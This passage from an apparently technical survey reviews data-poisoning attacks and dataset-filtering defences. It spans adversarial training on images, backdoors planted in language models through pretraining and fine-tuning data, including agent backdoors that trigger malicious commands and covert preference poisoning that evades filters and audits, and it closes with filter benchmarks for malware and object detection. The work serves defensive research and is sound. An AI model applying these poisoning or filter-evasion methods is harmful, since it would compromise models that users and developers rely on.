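The large gain on SVHN shrank to 0.3 points with TRADES. Clean accuracy fell in every comparison. On CIFAR-10 with a noise limit of 8, removing up to about 20% of the images improved robust accuracy, but removing more reduced it. The best share to remove also depended on the noise limit, which a defender may not know in advance.

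Lee and colleagues attribute the harm to memorisation. The network could reach 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images when they were in the training set, but scored 0% on them when they were left out. It did well on the easiest 5,000 images either way. In another test, ordinary training on only the 10,000 hardest images reached 77.6% clean accuracy, almost as high as with the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training on the same hard images reached 8.7% robust accuracy, which is worse than random guessing among ten classes.

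Hard images therefore contain patterns that help with ordinary inputs but fail under attack, which would explain why dropping them tends to lower clean accuracy. Lee and colleagues also tried keeping all the images and softening the labels of the hard ones, to train the network to be less confident about them. This gave higher robust accuracy than dropping the hard images in all 12 comparisons, for example 54.0% versus 52.6% on CIFAR-10.

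### The need for more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that, in a simple model, robust classification takes more training data than ordinary classification, which seems to conflict with culling. In the model, two classes form normally distributed clouds centred at $\theta$ and $-\theta$. There are $d$ features, the entries of $\theta$ have a typical size of 1, and the noise in each feature has a standard deviation $\sigma$ proportional to $d^{1/4}$. A simple learner flips the signs of the second class's examples, averages all $n$ training examples to get weights $w$, and classifies an input $x$ by the sign of $w^\top x$.

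1. A clean input from the first class scores about $d$, because each feature contributes about 1 on average.
2. Averaging leaves noise of about $\sigma/\sqrt n$ in each weight. With few examples, this noise is much larger than the true value of 1.
3. An attacker who can change every feature by $\varepsilon$ can lower the score by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, or roughly $\varepsilon d\,\sigma/\sqrt n$.
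4. To keep this below $d$, the learner needs $n$ to be at least about $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$.

A single training example can be enough for 1% error on clean inputs. But robustness to a fixed $\varepsilon$ requires about ten times as many examples when the number of features, $d$, rises a hundredfold. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can reduce that number of examples by more than a factor of about $\log d$.

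They also explain why MNIST is a special case. Its pixels are almost all black or white, so rounding each pixel removes small changes. In a simplified model of such data, a classifier that rounds its inputs needs no more examples for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. MNIST may therefore have more training examples than robustness requires, unlike CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network fitted the training images even under attack but reached only 47% robust accuracy on test images.

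Both findings can hold because the theorem concerns the number of examples drawn from one simple distribution, while culling changes which examples the model sees. Lee and colleagues found that removing the 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 images lowered robust accuracy from 51.8% to 49.7%, while removing the 10,000 hardest raised it to 53.4%.

An example may also be hard only because the data set contains few others like it. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn et al., 2023), a survey of 77 papers, reports that adversarial examples are common where training data are sparse. A defender can delete the isolated examples there or collect more of the same kind. Collecting more takes more work, but the model can then learn to handle such inputs.

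Adding data has also improved robustness much more than removing it. In *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation* (Nieth, Altstidl and colleagues, 2024), a network trained on the original CIFAR-10 had 54.2% robust accuracy. Adding a million synthetic images, picked at random from two million, raised this to 63.1%. Choosing the million by how much a network's confidence in similar images fluctuated during training gave 62.3%, or 63.6% when the choice kept the classes balanced. Fluctuation in confidence doesn't measure typicality, but the result suggests that selection matters less when data are plentiful.

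### Larger data sets

No test of culling on ImageNet-1K or a larger data set seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The largest labelled training set that Lee and colleagues used has 73,257 images. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports results on Tiny-ImageNet, but its method is nearly the opposite of culling. It keeps every image and adds adversarial noise only to the 20% to 30% of each batch on which the network is least stable. On Tiny-ImageNet and both CIFAR sets, this gave higher robust accuracy than adding noise to every image. Unstable images are not necessarily the ones that Lee and colleagues would drop, but the result is a reason not to assume that difficult examples are useless.

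It is therefore unknown whether culling helps at the scale of modern training sets. In a large collection, a rare kind of image may have thousands of similar examples, so a network might learn it instead of memorising it. A larger collection may also contain more rare kinds of image. Dong and colleagues found that the benefit disappears in larger networks, which suggests that culling may not help large models, but their networks were small by current standards. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes research in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grew with the model and the data set but levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images also fooled people. More data would not resolve that ambiguity, and nobody seems to have tested whether culling would. Xiong and colleagues note that most research on how data affect robustness uses only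 images, so the results may not carry over to text or other data.

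## Filtering text for language models

An attacker can't hide noise in text as they can in an image, because any change to a word is visible. But they can write the same thing in many ways, and can use a topic, a format or a style as a trigger. Developers also have far more text to check. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of examples, usually prompts paired with good answers.

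### What a text filter can measure

The simplest filters count words. Draganov and colleagues built one that compares how often each word $w$ occurs in the suspect data and in a reference data set:

$$\text{ratio}(w)=\frac{f_{\text{suspect}}(w)}{f_{\text{reference}}(w)+1/|D_{\text{reference}}|}.$$

Here $f$ is the word's share of all the words in a data set, and the term $1/|D_{\text{reference}}|$, where $|D_{\text{reference}}|$ is the size of the reference set, prevents division by zero. The filter discards every example that contains a word with a ratio above a threshold, which was chosen to flag at most 5% of an ordinary data set.

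For a text of $n$ tokens, perplexity (how improbable a language model rates the text) is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big).$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A nonsense word or a string of random characters raises it. Training loss is calculated like the logarithm of perplexity, but the defender computes it with the model being trained and usually only for the answer. High perplexity therefore means that the text is unusual, while high training loss means that the answer is unusual for its prompt.

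A filter can also use embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The spectral and clustering methods used on image features work on embeddings too.

A second language model can also judge each example. Draganov and colleagues tested two such judges. The basic judge reads up to 1,000 examples, describes any suspicious themes and flags every example that fits them. The "oracle" judge receives a full description of the attack and its target, which a real defender would not have.

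Influence filters estimate how much an example, or a single word in it, changes the model's behaviour. This estimate is closer to what the defender cares about than the text's wording is, but it requires a model trained on the suspect data.

Paraphrasing purifies text by having a second model rewrite every example in different words. This should destroy a trigger that depends on exact wording, but a good paraphrase will keep a trigger that is part of the meaning.

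### Attacks that text filters stop

Simple filters work well against standard poisoning. The word-frequency filter and the basic judge both removed all the "BadMagick" poison. The word-frequency filter flagged nothing else. The judge also flagged 6.0% of the non-poisoned examples, but these contained other undesirable content.

Draganov and colleagues also tried data sets that change a model's behaviour more broadly. One consists of facts about Hitler, and a model fine-tuned on it adopts his persona. Oracle versions of both filters removed all of this poison. On another data set, about Israeli dishes, the oracle judge again found all the poison, but the word filter found none. In a third test, the wording of innocent-looking answers encoded the answers to multiple-choice questions. A judge given the code removed all 1,035 encoded examples and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones. A judge can therefore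 catch covert poison if it is given a sign to look for and that sign is visible in each example.

Real defenders rarely know the sign in advance. Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, proposed a filter for text classifiers that searches for influential words instead. It first trains a small temporary classifier on a balanced part of the suspect data. For a word $w$ in an example $x$ labelled with class $c$, it then computes

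$$S(w,x,c)=f_c(x)-f_c(x\setminus w),$$

where $f_c(x)$ is the classifier's score for class $c$ and $x\setminus w$ is the text without the word. SCOUT averages this value over all the examples in the class that contain the word. If the average is above a chosen percentile, it discards those examples. A trigger should score high because it pushes the classifier towards the attacker's class whatever the rest of the text says.

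The table gives attack success rates for one small model, DistilBERT. ONION, an older defence, looks for words that make a sentence less natural. The first four triggers were planted in film reviews.

| Trigger | No defence | ONION | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 96.2% | 29.5% | 14.8% |
| A fixed sentence | 97.8% | 42.1% | 26.8% |
| A sentence structure | 98.9% | 71.6% | 56.3% |
| A writing style | 98.4% | 70.5% | 41.6% |
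| An app's name in mental-health texts | 100% | 67.2% | 44.2% |
| The word "fever" in descriptions of symptoms | 94.2% | 72.6% | 31.4% |

SCOUT did better than ONION on every trigger, and accuracy on clean film reviews fell by at most 0.6 points. It was least effective against triggers based on sentence structure, because deleting a single word often leaves the structure intact. Trigger words such as "fever" fit their context, so a filter for unnatural wording has little to detect, but SCOUT could still measure their effect on the classifier.

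The attacks still succeeded in a substantial share of cases. The defender must also know which class the attacker is targeting, or else run the method on every class. A percentile threshold always flags some words, and these may include legitimate ones such as "superb", which pushes a review towards "positive" much as a trigger would. Afane and colleagues tested mostly small classifiers, with no model above about a billion parameters, and left adaptive attackers to future work.

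Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, applied a similar idea to models that summarise documents. Their poison has no trigger. It consists of bad summaries, for example negative ones of positive articles, which shift how the model summarises everything. They estimate the influence of a training example $i$ on the loss for a validation example $t$ as

$$I(i,t)=-\nabla\ell_t^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i,$$

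where $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of an example's loss and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. A large value, positive or negative, means that giving example $i$ more weight would noticeably change how well the model handles $t$. An exact calculation is impractical for large models, so they use a fast approximation and average the result over 1,000 clean documents. They then check the most influential examples for mismatched sentiment, toxic language, factual errors and demographic bias.

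Between 85% and 92% of the flagged examples were poisoned. Thota and Nilizadeh made the model "unlearn" these examples through extra training steps that raise its loss on them, rather than deleting them and retraining. This restored 85.3% of the model's original behaviour on average, and 78% to 82% when the attacker tried to evade detection, for instance by using poison with only moderate influence. These are good results, but the 85% to 92% figure is the filter's precision, which doesn't measure how much poison it missed. The final checks also match the four kinds of harm in the experiments, so a defender facing a different kind would need a different check.

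Filtering has been less successful in other languages. *BhashaGuard* (Layek, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) filtered Hindi text using perplexity scores from several language models. The filter cut the average attack success rate by 46.4% when the trigger was an uncommon word and by 44.1% when it was an ordinary sentence. Without the filter, the attacks succeeded up to 68.4% and 98.9% of the time, respectively.

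### A fixed number of documents

Most of these experiments poisoned several per cent of a small data set. If attackers needed to poison the same share of a pretraining set, they would have to write an enormous amount of text, and larger models would be safer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether attackers need a fixed share.

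Models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters were each pretrained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The attack used poisoned documents to plant a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, in all three runs. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

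Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

To stop the attack in the pretraining experiment, a filter would have had to leave fewer than 250 poisoned documents, however much clean text there was. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, earlier work assumed that attackers need to poison a certain percentage of the data, so poisoning may be more feasible than people believed.

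Souly and colleagues measured how much poison an attack needs, but they did not test whether a filter would catch it. Each poisoned document contained hundreds of random tokens, so even a simple perplexity filter would probably have caught most of these documents. They also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text.

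Filtering out every document that contains the trigger may not be enough either. Souly and colleagues cite work in which a model learned to give chosen responses to particular prompts that never appeared in its training text.

### Backdoors that survive clean post-training

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether poison from pretraining survives later training on clean data. The researchers built agents that carry out requests by running commands on a computer. The backdoor makes the agent issue a malicious command when it encounters a trigger.

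Models of three sizes were pretrained on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. The models then went through three stages of clean training: fine-tuning on example answers, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The table gives the attack success rate after all three stages.

| Parameters | Trigger found in ordinary requests | Rare string placed by the attacker |
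|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Clean training barely weakened the stronger backdoor, whose success rate in the largest model fell from 92.0% after the first stage to 91.3% after the second. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks and almost never issued the malicious command without the trigger.

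To get these percentages, Hu and colleagues ran the agent 32 times on each prompt and counted a success if at least one run contained the malicious command. This overstates the risk in any single request. If each run has an independent 1% chance of producing the command, the chance of at least one success in 32 runs is $1-0.99^{32}$, or about 28%. The measure is more appropriate when an attacker needs the agent to fail only once over many uses.

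Hu and colleagues argue that filtering would be difficult. The poison is a small part of the data, so they think a filter would have to find nearly all of it. The poison can also look ordinary, since the most effective documents stated the link between the trigger and the command in normal prose, such as a technical note. Documents that imitated chat transcripts have a recognisable format that a filter could look for, but their success rate was only 3.2%, compared with 92.7% for prose.

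Hu and colleagues did not test this argument on a filter, and one of their experiments suggests that partial filtering could help. In single runs of the largest model with the rare-string trigger, reducing the poison from 0.1% to 0.01% of the data lowered the attack's success rate from 20.0% to 0.8%. A filter that removed a random 90% of the poison would have left the same amount. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the success rate was 1.4%, and they attribute the difference from 0.8% to chance. They didn't repeat this experiment with the more effective trigger. An attacker who expects a filter could also post more documents.

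Since nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run. A defender can do this without knowing the trigger.

### Filters that know the attack

Phantom Transfer, the attack that makes language models favour a chosen target, is a harder test of filtering because the poison contains no visible trigger or harmful instruction. It builds on "subliminal learning", an effect other researchers reported in 2025. They found that a model that likes owls can pass this preference to a second model through strings of numbers alone. The transfer largely failed when the two models came from different families.

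In Phantom Transfer, the poison is a set of short answers to ordinary questions, written by a model instructed to favour the target. Unlike subliminal learning, the attack works across model families.

Draganov and colleagues count 11 defences, but one is a control that deletes 10% of the examples at random. The table covers the six they tested most widely. Each figure is the share of answers that name the target as a favourite, averaged over four models and four targets (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom).

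| Defence | Target named |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Random removal (control) | 56% |
| Word frequency, basic | 52% |
| Word frequency, oracle | 53% |
| Judge, basic | 53% |
| Judge, oracle | 48% |
| Paraphrasing | 36% |
| Training on clean data instead | 0.3% |

The basic filters and the oracle word filter did about as well as random removal. The oracle word filter compared the poisoned data set with a clean version of it, so the poison was the only difference, but the filter reacted mostly to things like code formatting. The basic judge flagged at most 1.2% of the poisoned examples and 7.8% of the examples in a clean data set. The oracle judge had a small effect, with a lower rate than the control in 14 of 16 comparisons.

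Paraphrasing helped more, giving a lower rate than the control in 15 of 16 comparisons. For GPT-4.1 Mini and Reagan, the rate was 24% instead of 78%. Some of the effect therefore probably depends on exact wording, but most of it survived paraphrasing, and Draganov and colleagues still don't know which features of the text carry it.

They tested the other five defences only on GPT-4.1 Mini, which named the target 63% of the time on average without a defence. Four looked for outliers or clusters among embeddings, and the average stayed between 50% and 63%. The fifth, a classifier trained on thousands of examples of the actual poison, labelled by target, reduced the average to 32%. For Stalin, whose poison the classifier recognised best, the rate fell from 65% to 0%. The poison therefore leaves a statistical trace, but finding it took labelled examples of the same attack.

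### How far the Phantom Transfer results go

Unless stated otherwise, every example in these data sets was poisoned. This makes the poison very hard to catch with a filter that looks for outliers, because there is no clean majority for it to differ from. Removing 5% of such a data set leaves the other 95% poisoned. An attacker could create this situation by supplying a whole fine-tuning set, but not by posting a few web pages.

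The attack weakened when the researchers mixed in clean data. Its success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, so 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as 4,000 with 6,000. A defender with enough trusted data can therefore dilute the poison without finding it. But the attack still worked in one experiment where half the examples were clean, and models learned to favour Catholicism mainly when a prompt mentioned Reagan. This backdoor also survived the oracle judge and paraphrasing.

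Results varied widely between targets and models. When GPT-4.1 wrote the pro-Stalin data, none of the four models named Stalin more than 2% of the time. In a test with 30 public figures, training raised mentions of Marie Curie by 38 to 58 percentage points in three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, but had no effect on mentions of Pablo Picasso or George Orwell. Training worked for more targets on the largest model than on the smaller two. The individual figures are also noisy, because most come from a single training run. OLMo 2, an open model, named Stalin in 2% of its answers without a defence and in 35% after a random tenth of the data was removed.

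Checking the finished model sometimes revealed the attack. Draganov and colleagues asked models about their favourite things and loyalties, and used another model to judge the answers. The judge flagged a problem in every test of models with the plain pro-Reagan attack, compared with 30% of tests of a clean model, but it seldom identified the problem as a planted preference. For the conditional backdoor, it flagged a problem in 0% to 80% of tests, depending on the model, compared with 10% for the clean one. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones for either attack.

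### Share and count

Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, while Draganov and colleagues found that it depends on their share of the training data. The results probably differ because the model learns a different kind of behaviour from each attack. A rare trigger phrase almost never occurs in clean text, so training on clean examples does little to change what the model learns about it. A preference for one country over others affects answers to ordinary questions, and training on clean examples moves those answers back towards normal.

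If this explanation is right, the two attacks require different defences. Adding clean text does little against a rare trigger, so the defender has to find the poisoned documents. The defender can counter a broad preference by adding trusted data or by using a filter that removes poison at a higher rate than clean examples. A filter that removes both at the same rate leaves the poisoned share of the data unchanged. The two studies also differ in scale and training method, and nobody seems to have varied only the kind of behaviour planted.

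### A useful score with the wrong sign

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* studies attacks that hide a backdoor in training data developers have a reason to want, because the data improves a model's score on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. Scores improved in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario tested, and the backdoor worked at least 82% of the time. Each result comes from a single run, with 2% to 10% of the data poisoned.

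One of the two filters tested relies on poisoned examples having a high training loss, which is reasonable to expect when their answers are wrong. The paper measures the filter by its AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned example gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. A perfect filter has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows both filters.

| Task | High loss | High perplexity |
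|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.029 | 0.414 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 0.000 | 0.098 |
| Open-ended questions | 0.000 | 0.084 |

An AUROC near zero is far worse than guessing, but it means the loss did separate the two groups, with almost every poisoned example having a lower loss than almost every clean one. The loss was computed after two passes of training on the poisoned data, and by then the model had learned the backdoor. The trigger always leads to the same kind of answer, which is probably easier to learn than the correct answers to varied questions. If the defender reversed the score and discarded the examples with the lowest loss, the AUROC would be at least 0.971.

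The paper mentions that filtering in the opposite direction might help but doesn't test it. As with perplexity, the defender would still need to know which direction to use. That may depend on when the defender measures the loss as well as on the attack, because the same wrong answers would probably have had a high loss before fine-tuning.

A defender could avoid choosing between high-loss and low-loss examples by discarding both, but this either removes more clean data or limits how much poison can be removed. If they discarded the 2.5% of examples with the highest loss and the 2.5% with the lowest, even a score that ranked all the poisoned tweets at one end would catch only about a quarter of them, because 10% of the tweets were poisoned. Reversing the perplexity score would barely help with the multiple-choice questions, raising the AUROC only to 0.586.

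Paraphrasing was also unreliable. In the paper, three language models rewrote the poisoned multiple-choice questions. Triggers made of rare tokens disappeared completely, and invisible characters survived in at most 0.8% of examples. But a trigger based on the format of the answer options survived every time, and one based on the topic of AI survived in at least 99.58% of examples. Training on the rewritten questions still produced backdoors that worked more than 99% of the time for both of these triggers.

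## How far protection transfers, and what it costs

A filter's designers usually choose the attacks, data and settings for its tests. Comparisons on other data are a better test of the third premise, that removing suspicious examples stops the damage without doing too much harm of its own, and the fourth, that a score and threshold chosen in one setting keep working in another.

### What researchers usually test

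Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences, almost all from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. About 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10. (In their conclusion, Abad and colleagues write that these papers used no other data sets, but they don't write this in their introduction, and most defences were tested on three data sets.) Only about 20% used ImageNet-1K. The most common test attacks were BadNets and Blended, both from 2017.

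About 58% of the defences in the survey considered an adaptive attacker. Only about 5% of the papers reported how long the defence takes to run, and most did not discuss its effect on a model when there is no attack. Fewer than 5% of the defences work before training. The survey counts spectral signatures, a sanitizer that needs a network trained on the suspect data, as a defence during training, so this figure understates the share of sanitizers.

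### Fifteen defences at their default settings

Abad and colleagues ran over 3,000 experiments with 15 defences, five backdoor attacks and four network architectures. They used three data sets, MNIST, ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100, the last of which has small photographs in 100 classes. They poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the data and ran every defence on clean data as well. The successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

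Three of the defences clean the training set: spectral signatures, Meta-Sift and Incompatibility Clustering. Scale-Up filters inputs at test time by checking whether the model's answer stays the same when the pixel values are multiplied. The table gives the attack success rate against each defence on CIFAR-100, averaged over attacks and architectures, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Filter | No poison | 0.5% poison | 1% | 5% | 20% |
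|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | (69.1%) | 41.4% (53.6%) | 63.5% (57.9%) | 79.6% (55.0%) | 95.3% (46.5%) |
| Incompatibility Clustering | (69.2%) | 55.9% (69.2%) | 65.7% (68.5%) | 80.0% (66.7%) | 95.1% (63.9%) |
| Scale-Up | (62.4%) | 48.6% (62.2%) | 62.4% (63.2%) | 78.0% (61.2%) | 84.3% (55.5%) |
| Meta-Sift | (12.6%) | 8.3% (12.6%) | 22.7% (12.3%) | 47.5% (12.2%) | 68.3% (9.1%) |

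Without a defence or an attack, the four architectures had between 72% and 91% accuracy on CIFAR-100, averaging 80%. The undefended attack success rate ranged from 43% for WaNet to 99% for AdvDoor, averaging 74% over the five attacks. Averaged over the four amounts of poison, the success rate was 70% with spectral signatures and 74% with Incompatibility Clustering. These averages may not cover exactly the same runs, but they suggest that neither filter lowered the success rate much. Part of the rise from 41% to 95% probably reflects stronger attacks rather than a weaker filter, but the paper doesn't give the undefended rates for each amount of poison that would show how much.

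Meta-Sift did far better on ImageNet, where it reduced attack success from between 54% and 88% to at most 1.4%. Clean accuracy was about 71%, roughly the same as the undefended average of 69%. These results cover only BadNets, Blended and WaNet, all of which use wrong labels, because AdvDoor and Narcissus hardly worked on ImageNet even without a defence. On CIFAR-100, Meta-Sift reduced accuracy to 12.6% with no attack present.

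Spectral signatures failed on ImageNet, with attack success between 84% and 98% and accuracy of about 15%. Incompatibility Clustering has no ImageNet results and was one of three defences that did not always finish within ten hours. Defences that alter the model or its training also transferred badly. NAD, one of the best on CIFAR-100, reduced attack success there to between 20% and 33%, but on ImageNet it left a network with 0.1% accuracy.

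All these figures come from default settings, which probably understate how well several of the defences can work. This caveat matters more for Meta-Sift's accuracy than for the backdoors that survived spectral signatures. A defender would notice an accuracy of 12.6% in ordinary testing and could retune the filter without knowing about the attack. A surviving backdoor doesn't show up in ordinary tests, so the defender would have no reason to retune.

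Results also varied between identical runs. In ten repetitions of one BadNets experiment on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success fluctuated widely for more than half of them.

### A measure of variation between data sets

To measure how consistent a defence is, Abad and colleagues compare its attack success rates on different data sets under otherwise identical conditions. For defence $d$, their mean absolute difference score is

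$$\text{MADS}_d=\frac{1}{E\,|D|}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\left|\text{ASR}^{\,i}_{d,e}-\mu_{d,e}\right|,$$

where $E$ is the number of experiments, $|D|$ is the number of data sets, $\text{ASR}^{\,i}_{d,e}$ is the attack success rate on data set $i$ in experiment $e$, and $\mu_{d,e}$ is the average of that rate over the data sets. If an attack succeeds 5%, 20% and 95% of the time on three data sets, the average is 40%, the differences from it are 35, 20 and 55 points, and the score is 36.7. With three data sets, the highest possible score is 44.4.

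Most defences varied a great deal by this measure. A low score shows only that a defence performs consistently. A filter would score zero if it left attack success at 95% on every data set, or if it ruined the model on all of them. The three defences with scores near zero were Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB, none of which is a sanitizer. On ImageNet, Trap and Replace had about 14% accuracy and I-BAU about 2%, while PDB failed completely. The score is therefore useful only alongside the attack success rate and clean accuracy.

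### From one training method to another

A filter may also fail on familiar photographs if the developer trains the model differently. Pan and colleagues tested ASSET and seven older detectors in 56 attack settings, which included ordinary supervised learning, self-supervised learning with poisoned unlabelled images, and transfer learning. The table compares ASSET on CIFAR-10 with whichever older detector found the most poison on average.

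| Training | Best older detector | Poison found | Clean images flagged | Poison found by ASSET | Clean images flagged by ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Confusion Training | 83.5% | 5.0% | 95.8% | 1.5% |
| Self-supervised | Beatrix | 25.7% | 6.1% | 95.0% | 0.5% |
| Transfer | SPECTRE | 70.4% | 11.3% | 97.2% | 0.5% |

A different older detector performed best each time. Confusion Training needs labels, so it can't be used on unlabelled images. In transfer learning, it found none of the Blended poison, although it had found 98.1% in supervised training. Pan and colleagues attribute the weaker results in transfer learning to poisoned and clean images overlapping more in the existing network's features than in those of a network trained from scratch.

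Two of the three attacks on self-supervised learning succeeded less than 20% of the time even without a defence. The third, CTRL, succeeded 81.4% of the time without a defence, 81.3% after spectral signatures, 16.8% after Beatrix and 2.5% after ASSET.

Finding most of the poison did not always stop the attack. In one transfer-learning test, Confusion Training found 94.6% of the BadNets poison, but the attack still succeeded 93.2% of the time, compared with 97.5% without a defence. *SCR* (2026), which compares a new filter with eight others on 12 attacks, marks detection as failed when a filter finds less than 80% of the poison, so Confusion Training's result would not count as a failure.

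ASSET was less reliable against an attacker who knew its full design, including the network architectures. BadNets then succeeded 58.3% of the time after filtering, two other attacks slightly over 20%, and the remaining four at most 11.4%. When the defender used a different architecture from the one the attacker expected, no attack succeeded more than 8.6% of the time. Making the network unlearn the flagged images reduced the success rate of even the fully informed attacks to 3.2% or less. In one case, though, ASSET had wrongly flagged 37% of the clean images, and unlearning them lowered clean accuracy to 71.2%.

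Other researchers have found further limits. *DeDe* (2024) reports that ASSET fails completely against a backdoor attack on CLIP, which Pan and colleagues had left out of their study. In *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), ASSET wrongly flagged 38% of clean images in a test on MNIST, compared with at most 8.1% in Pan and colleagues' main supervised tests on CIFAR-10. Both papers propose rival detectors, so neither comparison is neutral.

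### Malware

Developers of malware detectors often take their training labels from antivirus programs. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an attack that exploits this practice. Antivirus programs rely heavily on specific byte patterns, while a learned detector responds to broader properties of a file. A small change can therefore reverse a file's antivirus label while leaving the file almost the same to the detector. The training set then contains mislabelled near-copies of a target file.

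They targeted 60 programs, half malicious and half harmless, and tested eight detectors that represent files in six different ways. The poison made up 3.7% of the training set. Five filters each removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, enough to remove all the poison if they had ranked it highest. The table gives average attack success rates with labels from one antivirus program and from 13 combined.

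| Defence | One antivirus program | 13 antivirus programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 92.1% |
| Spectral signatures | 93.1% | 86.7% |
| Centre distance and slab | 90.4% | 86.2% |
| Beatrix | 88.8% | 83.1% |
| Loss-based filter | 88.5% | 82.1% |
| SCAn | 92.5% | 84.3% |
| Voting with five groups | 88.9% | 86.4% |

The largest improvement was on a detector that turns files into pictures, where the loss-based filter reduced attack success from 100% to 55%. Voting was unlikely to work in this test because, with five groups, its guarantee covers at most two poisoned files, and the attack used 100 for each target.

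Yang and colleagues explain that the filters detect outliers, odd losses or signs of a trigger, but the poisoned files are close to normal ones and have no trigger. They suggest limiting the number of very similar files in the training set, since the poison consists of many variants of the same programs. This defence would rely on similarity across the group instead of a property of each file, but they did not test it. They also do not report accuracy on ordinary files after filtering, so it is unknown how much, if at all, these weak defences reduce it.

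Filtering has worked against another attack on malware detectors. In *Data Sanitization Approach to Mitigate Clean-Label Attacks Against Malware Detection Systems*, Ho, Reddy and colleagues (2022) used an ensemble of models to remove files whose classification was unusually sensitive to noise in their features. Accuracy on malware carrying the attack's backdoor rose from 3.4% to 93.2%. They tested one clean-label attack on one data set, with two model architectures.

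Lin and colleagues' image filter assumes the opposite, that a trigger makes the model's answer unusually stable under noise. Both assumptions may be right for the attacks in question, but a defender who applied either rule in the other setting could keep the poison and discard clean data.

### Military object detection

An object detector has to locate the objects in a picture as well as identify them. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) tested filters against an attack that adds a small visible patch to training pictures and changes the labels. They used two standard collections of everyday scenes, MS COCO and VOC2007, and 1,456 pictures of military and civilian vehicles they had gathered themselves. The table gives the AUROC, for which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

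| Pictures | PaDiM | PAD | AutoDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 0.538 | 0.902 | 0.941 |
| VOC2007 | 0.555 | 0.725 | 0.970 |
| MS COCO | 0.637 | 0.633 | 0.965 |

PaDiM is a factory inspection method for finding defects in products. Three other inspection methods did no better than guessing on MS COCO, so the researchers did not test them further. Pictures of the same product are nearly identical, so a defect stands out, but ordinary scenes vary too much for a patch to stand out in the same way. PAD, which was designed to find patches, did well on the vehicle images but much less well on the more varied collections.

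AutoDetect, the paper's own filter, uses a network that has learned to compress and rebuild ordinary pictures but rebuilds unfamiliar patches badly. It averages the rebuilding error over small squares and scores the picture by its worst square. The network was trained only on MS COCO, but the filter also worked on the vehicle pictures after 99 clean ones were used to establish what errors are normal.

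The score therefore transferred to new pictures, but not to patches of every size. The squares were 25 pixels wide, the same as the patch. For patches 15 and 10 pixels wide on MS COCO, the AUROC fell to 0.527 and 0.503. Using squares 15 pixels wide raised the AUROC to 0.831 for 15-pixel patches but lowered it from 0.965 to 0.853 for 25-pixel ones. The best square size depends on the patch size, which the defender doesn't know in advance.

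Liezenga and colleagues measured only detection and did not train an object detector on the filtered data. The attack was also weak on the vehicle pictures, succeeding at most 10% of the time when 20% of them were poisoned. Poisoning 40% raised the success rate to as much as 52%, but the detector then also mislabelled many pictures without a patch.

### The arithmetic of rare poison

Half the pictures in the AutoDetect detection tests contained a patch. Real poison may be far rarer, and the same filter then discards many more clean examples for each poisoned one it finds. Suppose a data set has $P$ poisoned and $C$ clean examples, and a filter has recall $r$, the share of poison it finds, and false positive rate $f$. Then

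$$\text{poison left}=(1-r)P,\qquad \text{clean examples lost}=fC,$$

$$\text{share of discarded examples that are poison}=\frac{rP}{rP+fC}.$$

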